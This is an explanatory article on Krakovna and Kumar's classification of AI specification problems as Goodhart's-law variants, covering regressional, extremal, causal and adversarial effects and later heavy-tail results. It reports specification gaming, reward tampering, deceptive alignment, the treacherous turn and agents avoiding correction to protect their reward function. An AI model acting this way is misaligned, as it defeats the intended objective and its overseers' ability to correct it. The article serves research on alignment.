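# Krakovna and Kumar's classification of specification problems as variants of Goodhart's law

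## What are Goodhart's law and the levels of specification?

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* is a short essay on AI safety by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind. They published it in August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. A specification problem arises when the objective an AI system pursues differs from the one its designers had in mind. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, says that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. Krakovna and Kumar asked whether each known kind of specification problem corresponds to a known way that such measures fail. They hoped that a consistent classification would help researchers find solutions for whole classes of problems, including ones not yet identified.

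### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976, and the bank's *Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists the paper as the first reference to what became known as Goodhart's law.

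These regularities linked the quantity of money to the rest of the economy. A central bank might notice that some measure of money moves with spending, set a target for that measure, and then find that the two no longer move together. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, also from the Reserve Bank, describes a comparison of developed countries by the economist Andersen. In each country, the targeted measure of money was related to the economy differently from the untargeted measures, which suggests that people had responded to the targeting. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

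Neither wording explains why the measure fails. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that at least four mechanisms can make a proxy fail when someone optimises it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He and David Manheim then developed the idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), which defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. Below, U* is the true objective (what the designer wants) and U is the proxy.

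In their formal setting, a regulator cannot observe U* and so acts on U alone. The regulator picks a threshold and keeps only the states of the world in which U lies above it. This process, called selection, changes which states remain without changing the states themselves, and it is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require an intervention, which is an action that changes the system, and adversarial effects require a second agent with its own goal.

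### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high U also selects for the error in U. Suppose U = U* + X, where X is random noise. A high U usually reflects both a high U* and a high X, so U* tends to be lower than U. Garrabrant illustrated all four variants with basketball. In the regressional example, height correlates with ability and directly helps, but the best player at the time was only 6′3″, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good.

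To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, let U* and X be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of their sum U comes from U*, so the expected value of U* for a given U is U/2. An option that scores U = 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5, and the chance that its true value reaches 3 is below 2 per cent. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. On average, the proxy overstates the value of both options but still ranks them correctly.

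For this reason Garrabrant regarded regressional Goodhart as by far the most benign variant, and he advised still choosing the option with the highest U. Regressional Goodhart is also the hardest variant to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the objective differ at all. A more accurate proxy reduces it. If the noise in the example had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, a score of 3 would imply an expected true value of 2.4. Someone who also wants an accurate estimate of U* can optimise one proxy and then check the result with another whose error is independent, as machine-learning practitioners do when they hold back part of their data for testing.

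Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing for a high U reaches a region where U no longer tracks U*. For example, height correlates with basketball skill, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, would have struggled to play. He reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The correlation comes from people of ordinary height, and people like Wadlow are too rare to affect it much.

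Garrabrant's mathematical example shows how the extremal case differs from the regressional one. U and U* are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a large circle around the origin can occur. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. With more draws, the chosen point at first improves on both U and U*. After enough draws, it lies close to the edge of the circle, where U is at its maximum and U* is near zero, because the outcome now depends on the boundary rather than the correlation. Removing the circle eliminates the extremal effect but not the regressional one.

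Manheim and Garrabrant separate two forms of extremal Goodhart. One, which they call model insufficiency, comes from a proxy that is too simple. The same relation holds everywhere, but the designer saw only part of the range and left out terms that were negligible there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that U* = s − 0.01s³ for some quantity s, and that the designer has seen only values of s near 1 and uses U = s. At s = 1 the proxy is off by 0.01. At s = 10, U is 10 but U* is 0, and at s = 20, U is 20 but U* is −60. More data or a richer model could in principle have prevented this.

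In a change of regime, the relation between the proxy and the true value differs between regions, so a designer can have it exactly right for everything observed so far and still be wrong beyond that. Manheim and Garrabrant's model adds one constant to the proxy below some threshold and a different constant above it. In an invented example, the true value U* equals the proxy U up to U = 5 and equals U − 10 beyond that. An optimiser that moves from U = 5 to U = 6 lowers the true value from 5 to −4, and no one could have predicted the drop from data below the threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant's physical examples are wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, and the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

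Garrabrant's remedy for extremal Goodhart is to choose an option with a high U, but not one so high that it belongs to a drastically different domain from the one where the proxy worked. He names two techniques for this: quantilisation, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the single best, and regularisation, which penalises extreme or overly complex solutions. Both give up some of the proxy's apparent gains, which would be pointless if regressional Goodhart were the only problem.

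### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy U correlates with the objective U* without causing it. U* may cause U, or a third factor may cause both. Raising U by a route that does not pass through U* then leaves U* unchanged. In the basketball example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain in *Embedded Agency*.

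An effect is causal Goodhart if it goes away when one selects a case where the proxy U is already high instead of raising U. The remedy, where possible, is to choose among existing options by their proxy values without changing those values. If an intervention is unavoidable, the remedy is to work out the causal structure first and check that the proxy causes the goal. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example and thought such errors were easy to avoid, but the 2019 essay gives reward tampering as an example.

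Manheim and Garrabrant call the purest form metric manipulation, in which the regulator sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. The grades go up but the students have learned nothing more, so the grades no longer carry information about learning. In two related forms, the regulator intervenes on a common cause of U and U*, or on a link in the causal chain between them. All of these failures can happen even when the regulator's model is correct. For example, a planner may understand perfectly how wind speed varies across a region and still change that pattern by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

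Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent, whose goal W competes with U* for the same resources. If that agent knows that someone is selecting on U, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant considered this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. He also applied it to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is too weak to take over, then pursues its own ends.

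Goodhart himself later worked on a version of the adversarial case. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data and publishes it, after which people put effort into altering their own data to get better predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credit score rises by 2 points for each unit of some input, and that shifting the input by a units takes effort that the applicant values at a²/2 points. The applicant's net gain is 2a − a²/2, which is largest at a = 2, so the score rises by 4 points with no change in creditworthiness. If the rule gave the input twice the weight, the inflation would be four times as large. A statistician who knows how much effort manipulation takes can correct for this by subtracting 4 points from everyone. Applicants will still waste effort manipulating their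 data, because anyone who didn't would score 4 points too low.

That correction depends on knowing what the other agents can do and what they would give up to do it. Garrabrant had only two suggestions for the general case. The first was to keep the proxy secret, which may work against people, as when a firm does not tell employees which metrics it uses, but he thought it unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary. The second was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little room to influence the result. He stressed that this was not a good plan, just the one he had. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power. A proxy that has held up under weak optimisation may therefore have been exposed only to the milder variants.

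### Specification, robustness and assurance

The other classification, from DeepMind, sorts AI safety problems into three areas by what has to go right. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues presented it in September 2018 in *Building safe artificial intelligence*, the first post on the company's safety research blog. They expected their views to change but felt that the three areas "cover a sufficiently wide spectrum" to be useful for ongoing and future research, as quoted in the notice *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

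*Safe Machine Learning*, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopts the division and defines its categories briefly. Specification means defining the system's purpose. Robustness means designing the system to withstand perturbations, such as conditions that differ from those in training. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does, before and during its operation. *Safe Machine Learning* places reward hacking and side effects under specification, safe exploration under robustness, and interpretability under assurance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories in its introductory briefs.

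*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the field in a similar way, using three steps from safety engineering: specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. Reward hacking and side effects still fall under specification, but robustness no longer has its own category. Resistance to tampering belongs to design, and robustness testing belongs to verification. The specification category has changed less than the rest between these schemes, and it is the only one that Krakovna and Kumar set out to map.

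### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Within that category, the DeepMind scheme distinguishes three descriptions of a system's objective. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* defines the ideal specification as a perfect description of what the human designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer states for the agent, such as a reward function, which assigns a numerical score to what the agent does. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper that Krakovna and Kumar co-authored, call these "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

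An experiment in that paper shows how they can differ. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, receiving a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. The ideal specification was to visit the spheres in the right order, and the design specification rewarded that, but the revealed specification was to follow the partner. During training, nobody could have told the two objectives apart by watching the agent, so Shah and colleagues argue that a system has no unique revealed objective, only one relative to an environment.

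The 2018 scheme classifies specification problems by which two levels of specification differ. Design problems are differences between the ideal and design specifications. Side effects are the standard example, as when a robot rewarded for crossing a room breaks a vase in its way because the reward function has no term for the vase. Emergent problems are differences between the design and revealed specifications. In these cases the stated objective may be faultless, but the agent's behaviour serves something else, as when an agent tampers with the process that computes its reward.

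The border between design and emergent problems depends on what counts as the design specification. For Krakovna and Kumar, it is the stated objective. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses the same scheme but describes the design specification as what the designer implements, including the environment and the training algorithm. If a bug in the environment's code lets an agent overwrite its reward, the result is an emergent problem under the first reading and a design problem under the second. The 2019 essay deals with this by adding a separate level for the code that runs. It also adds a level between the ideal and design specifications.

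## How does the post match each specification problem to a Goodhart variant?

Krakovna and Kumar first match design problems to regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, and emergent problems to causal ones. This matching is too coarse in two ways. It places two Goodhart variants in the gap between the ideal and design specifications but does not distinguish between them. The gap between the design and revealed specifications covers everything from writing down an objective to watching the agent act, so the matching does not show where a causal effect comes from. Krakovna and Kumar therefore split each gap by adding a level.

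### Five levels and four gaps

The model specification comes between the ideal and design specifications, and is the best approximation of the ideal that a chosen formalism allows. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the formalism determines which states of the world the reward function can refer to. The model specification is then the reward function over those states that best captures what the designer wants, though the designer may fail to find it and write down a worse one.

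The implementation specification comes between the design and revealed specifications. It is the objective as it exists in running code, including the code of the agent and the environment. A bug that lets the agent overwrite its reward is therefore a mismatch between the design and implementation specifications.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Problem | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot express exactly what the designer wants | Model design | Regressional |
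| Model to design | The designer states a worse objective than the formalism allows | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The running system lets the agent change how its reward arises | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent's behaviour does not serve the implemented objective | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration, and mesa-optimisers | No single variant |

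Adversarial Goodhart has no row of its own, because an adversary could exploit a difference at any level from the ideal specification down to the implementation.

### Where the proxy and the true objective have their maxima

An agent that optimises well ends up at the maximum of the proxy U, so Krakovna and Kumar ask where that maximum lies relative to the maximum of the true objective U*. The invented values below show how its position differs between the four problems.

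| Problem | Intended behaviour | U | U* | Unintended behaviour | U | U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | Heat the house to 20.4 °C | 9 | 10 | Heat it to 20 °C | 10 | 9 |
| Specification gaming | Finish the boat race | 10 | 10 | Circle for points | 12 | 0 |
| Side effects | Move the box, vase intact | 10 | 10 | Move the box, vase broken | 10 | 4 |
| Tampering | Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 | Change the reward and deliver everything | 3 | 1 |

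In the model design problem, the best reward function the formalism allows peaks slightly away from the true optimum, which is a regressional effect. Suppose the people in a house are most comfortable at 20.4 °C, but the formalism allows only reward functions that peak at a whole number of degrees. The best one peaks at 20, so a system that maximises it will miss the true optimum by 0.4 °C. A richer formalism would reduce the loss, but the designer also needs one simple enough to work with.

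In specification gaming, the intended behaviour is only a local maximum of U, and U has a higher maximum elsewhere. Krakovna and Kumar's example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, human players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. Researchers trained an agent on the score and expected it to race, but it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

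Krakovna and Kumar classify the boat race as extremal Goodhart due to a change of regime. The designers had ordinary racing in mind, where more points go with more progress. A boat that strays slightly from the track misses targets and loses points. Circling in the lagoon is a very different behaviour that scores higher, and there more points no longer go with more progress.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the error to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward adds points when some measure of progress rises and subtracts the same number when it falls. A lap of the lagoon ends where it began, so its rewards would add up to zero.

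The layout of the course mattered too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, argues that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had stood in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. A designer therefore has to examine the reward function together with its environment. The collection describes a similar failure in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, where many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of pursuing the amulet that wins the game.

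With side effects, the intended behaviour is still a global maximum of U, but so are many harmful behaviours. In the *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) version of the vase example, a robot has to move a box across a room. If U depends only on the box's position, its value is the same whether or not the vase survives. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal Goodhart due to model insufficiency. The designer left out a term that made no difference as long as no vase was in the way.

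The tie in the table assumes that both routes deliver the box equally well. If U also rewards speed and the route through the vase is shorter, breaking the vase scores higher. An agent can also do damage by closing off options. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent earns reward for reaching a goal and has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box to the right takes longer but lets the agent move it back later. Pushing it down is irreversible, which the reward function does not penalize.

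### Tampering in Rocks and Diamonds

In tampering, the agent raises U by changing another of its causes. Krakovna and Kumar's example is Rocks and Diamonds, a simulated grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Krakovna and Kumar co-authored, give the reward as

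U = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b can each be +1 or −1. The designer wants a = 1 and b = −1, but the program starts with values that reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both values. The agent can also step on the tile for a or b and flip its sign.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that plays optimally sets both values to +1 and delivers everything. With one diamond and two rocks, this gives a reward of 3, compared with 1 for delivering only the diamond under the correct settings. Krakovna and Kumar define U* as the number of diamonds delivered, which is 1 in both cases. Everitt and colleagues' intended reward also subtracts the number of rocks, so by that measure the true value falls from 1 to −1.

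Krakovna and Kumar draw the causal structure as U* → U ← W. Delivering diamonds affects the reward, but so does W, which here stands for the settings a and b. In other problems, W could be the human feedback that trains a reward function, the sensors that supply its input, or the status of a shutdown button. In a second version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view and then walk to the goal area to collect the reward.

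Tampering and specification gaming can both raise U without raising U*, so the values of U and U* alone do not distinguish them. In specification gaming, the boat exploits a scoring rule that stays the same, while in tampering, the agent in Rocks and Diamonds changes the rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that this distinction depends on which part of the environment is labelled as the reward function. Without that label, stepping on the tile for b is like any other move that leads to more reward.

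### How the remedies work

For specification gaming and side effects, the essay lists three remedies, all of which involve taking the proxy less literally. Quantilisation does this by adding randomness. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on the method, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores market crashes. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary trading plans would cause a crash. A quantiliser that picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of ordinary plans makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so the chance of a crash is at most 1 per cent. A maximiser always picks the highest-scoring plan, so it would be certain to cause a crash if that plan was one of the harmful ones.

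The guarantee depends on having a safe source of ordinary plans, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where it would come from. They also note that a quantilising agent has no particular reason to keep the method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

Inverse reward design avoids extrapolating the proxy to situations its designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward function as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

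P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then turns the stated proxy into a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

In the Lavaland experiments, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in training as one that ignores it, so the robot cannot infer which one the designer meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for crossing the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and that the reward for a detour is −3. A robot that maximises average reward would cross, since the average is 0, while one that avoids the worst case would take the detour. The method therefore needs cautious planning as well as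 uncertainty about the reward, and a cautious robot will also avoid unfamiliar terrain that is harmless.

Impact measures add a general term to the objective to cover preferences that the designer left out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests penalising the difference between the future that results from the agent's behaviour and the one that would have followed if the agent had stayed passive. In the vase example, both routes move the box, but only one breaks the vase. If the routes are otherwise equally good, even a small penalty is enough to make the agent choose the one that leaves the vase intact. If breaking the vase saves time, the penalty has to outweigh the time saved.

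These three remedies are aimed at other problems. For tampering, the essay recommends changing the causal graph so that the agent gains nothing by interfering. In approval-direction, for example, the agent takes the action an overseer would rate most highly, instead of the action that leads to the most reward later. The rating applies to the action itself, so the agent cannot raise its rating by changing how a reward is calculated afterwards.

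The essay also suggests introducing counterfactual variables. The agent predicts what its reward function would have been if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, then optimises that function. In Rocks and Diamonds, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. The user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds and gains nothing by flipping the actual settings. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may still have a reason to seek information by harmful means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

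### Later work on tampering incentives

Everitt and colleagues published their analysis in the same month as the essay and revised it in 2021. They draw the causal paths from an agent's actions to its reward and check whether any runs through the reward function's settings. The agent can gain by tampering with those settings only if such a path exists, and even then it may not.

One remedy they analyse is to let the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. The result depends on how the agent plans. If it takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current function, so in Rocks and Diamonds it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though the current function will govern all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

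These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, the remedies share the principle of removing causal links that give the agent a reason to tamper.

In 2020, Kumar and other researchers also built REALab, a platform for studying tampering experimentally. Other work used decoupled feedback, in which people judge hypothetical behaviour. In the 2021 revision, Everitt and colleagues still named practical algorithms and experimental tests as the next step. They added that preventing tampering leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward function. In the essay's terms, closing the gap between design and implementation does not narrow the gap between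 model and design, so the boat would still circle in the lagoon even if no agent could alter its score.

### Selection and control

Krakovna and Kumar also connect their mapping to a distinction Abram Demski draws in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one, so only the final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that keeps generating and testing candidate solutions. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. Every action counts and affects which options remain.

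Krakovna and Kumar regard the design specification as the product of selection, since a designer can compare several reward functions before using one. They regard the revealed specification as the product of control, since an agent changes the world as it acts. Design problems are therefore difficulties with selection, and emergent problems are difficulties with control. This division fits the Goodhart variants, because regressional and extremal effects need only selection, while causal effects need an intervention.

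Demski does not draw a sharp line between selection and control. A chess program plays a game move by move, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching many possibilities, which is selection. Demski also observes that researchers who use reinforcement learning often care only about getting a good agent at the end. Used this way, training is closer to selection, so a trained agent's behaviour reflects both processes.

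### Mesa-optimisers

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the training objective. Krakovna and Kumar first placed such models in the gap between design and implementation. In an update, they moved these models to the gap between implementation and revealed behaviour, because a model can learn the wrong objective even when the implementation matches the ideal specification.

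Krakovna and Kumar also apply the four Goodhart variants one level down, where the training process replaces the designer, the training objective replaces U*, and the model's own objective replaces U. They match the variants to four kinds of misalignment from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In each kind, the model does well in training but its own objective differs from the training objective.

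Approximate alignment corresponds to regressional Goodhart. The model cannot represent the training objective exactly, so some error remains, as with a heating system that can only aim for whole degrees. Side-effect alignment corresponds to extremal Goodhart. A cleaning robot might learn to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean in training. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust again, it will do so in order to keep sweeping.

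Instrumental alignment corresponds to causal Goodhart. Another cleaning robot might learn to maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do that is to clean the floor. Later, it finds that it can fill the vacuum cleaner without cleaning the floor, by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant.

Deceptive alignment corresponds to adversarial Goodhart. The model understands the training objective and pursues it only to avoid modification. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, the training objective is to reach corner A of a grid, but the model's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training can modify the model after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If the model goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two rounds, it keeps its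 objective and can reach B in the remaining three. Hubinger and colleagues themselves link deceptive alignment to adversarial Goodhart, with performance in training as the proxy and performance after training as the goal. They also class it as a form of instrumental alignment, so the causal and adversarial matches overlap.

Krakovna and Kumar's classification also includes suboptimality alignment, which they do not match to any variant. This occurs when a model performs well because of a flaw in its reasoning. For example, a robot might aim to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly predict that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

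## Do the matches hold up?

Krakovna and Kumar asked readers to tell them which correspondences were wrong. They were also unsure whether the model specification separates regressional from extremal Goodhart, and where adversarial Goodhart belongs. The distinction between extremal and causal effects is also less clear than their mapping suggests.

### Regressional or extremal?

In the mapping, a loss is regressional if it comes from the limits of the formalism, and extremal if the designer states a worse objective than the formalism allows. Krakovna and Kumar concede that a poorly chosen formalism could depart systematically from the ideal, which would produce extremal effects.

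Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper supports this doubt. They class a failure as extremal when the proxy is too simple, whether the designer had too little data or preferred a simpler measure. A designer who chooses a tractable formalism is also preferring a simpler measure, yet Krakovna and Kumar match that choice to regressional Goodhart.

An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose again that U* = s − 0.01s³, that s can take any value from 0 to 20, and that the formalism allows only straight lines. The true optimum is near s = 5.8, where U* is about 3.8. The line that best fits the range from 0 to 2 slopes upwards, so a system that maximises it goes to s = 20, where U* is −60. The line that best fits the whole range slopes downwards, so the system stays at s = 0, where U* is 0.

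In both cases the designer has stated the best objective available, so all of the loss comes from the difference between the ideal and model specifications. The loss in this example is still far more serious than missing the ideal temperature by 0.4 °C. Krakovna and Kumar do not say in which situations the model specification has to approximate the ideal, and the outcome here depends on that choice.

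Manheim and Garrabrant also show that a single kind of omission can produce either variant. Suppose a regulator ignores a second cause of a metric. If that cause varies in the same way as the error the regulator already expected, it adds noise and worsens the regressional effect. If it varies differently, the result is model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart. This suggests that the error's distribution matters more than the design stage at which it arises.

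### How the tail of the error matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy U as the true goal U* plus an error. They find that what happens to U* among the options with the highest U depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), an Alignment Forum post, explains why. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. Errors large enough to produce a very high U on their own are therefore extremely rare, so the top options usually combine a fairly large error with a fairly high true value. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are less rare, and the top options may score highly almost entirely because of them.

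*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the outcomes by what happens to the true value. The table covers cases where the true values have a light tail.

| Error | Relation to U* | Effect of selecting for ever higher U | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, and less variable than U* | Independent or correlated | U* keeps rising | Benign |
| Heavy-tailed | Independent | U* rises, then falls back towards its average | Weak |
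| Heavy-tailed | Tends to be larger when U* is low | U* falls to its minimum | Strong |

The labels vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang already call the middle case "strong" because U and U* can become negatively correlated among the top options.

That case undermines Garrabrant's advice to choose the option with the highest U when only regressional Goodhart is at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are heavy-tailed, selection can become counterproductive if it keeps a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between U and U*. That share is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and still about 14 per cent for a correlation of 0.99.

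The strong case requires the error to depend on the true value, U*. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, U* averages 1, and low values of U* tend to come with large errors. For a high threshold m, options that score above m have an expected true value of about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. If η = 1, options that score above 10 have an expected true value of about 0.01 when b = 3 and about 0.001 when b = 4, so a thinner tail makes the outcome worse in this example.

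Even normally distributed errors can make a high score a poor sign of a high true value if the errors depend on the true value. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an example in which true values have a variance of 1 and errors have a variance of 4. If the errors are independent of the true values, an option that scores 20 has an expected true value of 4. The comment then limits the errors to options whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Almost every option that scores 20 now has a true value of at most 1 and an enormous error.

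That post assumes that error and true value are independent because it was meant to study regressional Goodhart. One author explained that making U* arbitrarily bad would require some dependence between the two, and regarded extremal Goodhart as more important overall. A reader objected that independence is implausible, using the example of smiling faces. They normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than humans, and that change doesn't resemble random noise. Answering a similar objection, an author agreed that the assumption was strong but expected similar results under much weaker ones.

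Returning to the average can cancel the benefit of training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers models trained on a reward learned from human feedback, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, some models can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

These results suggest a way to repair the first row of Krakovna and Kumar's mapping, though none of the formal papers proposes it. The repaired claim would be that a formalism's limits cause a regressional effect if the error is independent of the true value, and that this effect is benign if the error also has a light tail. In the straight-line example, the error is not independent of the true value. A related comment from May 2023 suggests that designers should choose a model specification with light-tailed error.

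Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that nobody can check this in advance, because measuring the error requires a formal statement of U*. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers should limit how far they optimise. They are right that the error can't be measured in advance, but there is little formal evidence for treating the strong case as the default. The theorems cover a few families of distributions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi demonstrate their strong case with one constructed example.

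### What counts as a Goodhart effect?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that regressional Goodhart is not an instance of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average, selecting for height still works at the top of the range. The best player may not be the tallest, but height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected for it, and selection has not made it worse. The post proposes either dropping the category or counting only failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

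The post concedes that correlations usually shrink when one looks only at the top of a range. For example, if U* and the noise are independent normal variables with equal variance, the correlation between U and U* falls from 0.71 overall to about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent. This counts as a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, under which optimisation makes the statistical relation collapse. Yet the expected true value is still half the score, so choosing the highest U remains the best policy, as the critic says.

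Manheim replied that the 2018 paper already addressed some of these points. It connects regressional Goodhart more clearly to the idea that "tails come apart". Even when U and U* are strongly correlated, the option with the highest U may not have the highest U*. This explains the category but does not settle whether Goodhart's law should include it. The results on heavy tails are a better defence of including it, because with heavy tails an independent error alone can make further selection counterproductive.

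*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also describes a failure that fits poorly into Krakovna and Kumar's account. An agent was learning to navigate a room, and the episode ended without penalty if it walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were common and positive ones hard to get, so the agent learned to leave quickly with a score of 0. If reaching the goal would have scored above 0, the intended behaviour was still the global maximum of U, but the agent never found it. Krakovna and Kumar explain design problems by where the maxima lie, which assumes that the agent reaches the highest one.

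### Extremal or causal?

Krakovna and Kumar do not apply Garrabrant's test to their examples. Under that test, a causal Goodhart effect disappears when one selects for a high value of the proxy U instead of raising it.

For the boat race, suppose someone randomly generates many ways of steering and keeps the one with the highest score. With enough samples, some boats will circle in the lagoon, and one of those will score highest. The failure still occurs without any intervention on the score, which supports the extremal label.

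For tampering, suppose the reward settings stay correct in every sampled run of Rocks and Diamonds. The best run then delivers only the diamond and earns 1, so the failure disappears, which supports the causal label. But if the samples also include runs in which the agent sets both values to +1 and delivers everything, one of those runs earns the highest reward, 3. The failure then returns, and tampering is no longer causal by the same test.

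The boat race's classification can change too. If the samples come only from ordinary human races, the highest score probably belongs to a good race. The circling failure then disappears, so the test classes it as causal. So the test gives a definite answer only once someone has decided which worlds belong in the sample. Manheim and Garrabrant come close to this point when they note that a mistake about causes can lead to extremal or worse regressional effects if the regulator selects instead of intervening.

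The answer also depends on who is optimising. An agent that flips a reward setting intervenes on the world, so from its position the problem is causal Goodhart. A training process that tries many agents and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting among candidates, some of which may tamper, so from the trainer's position the same behaviour is extremal Goodhart.

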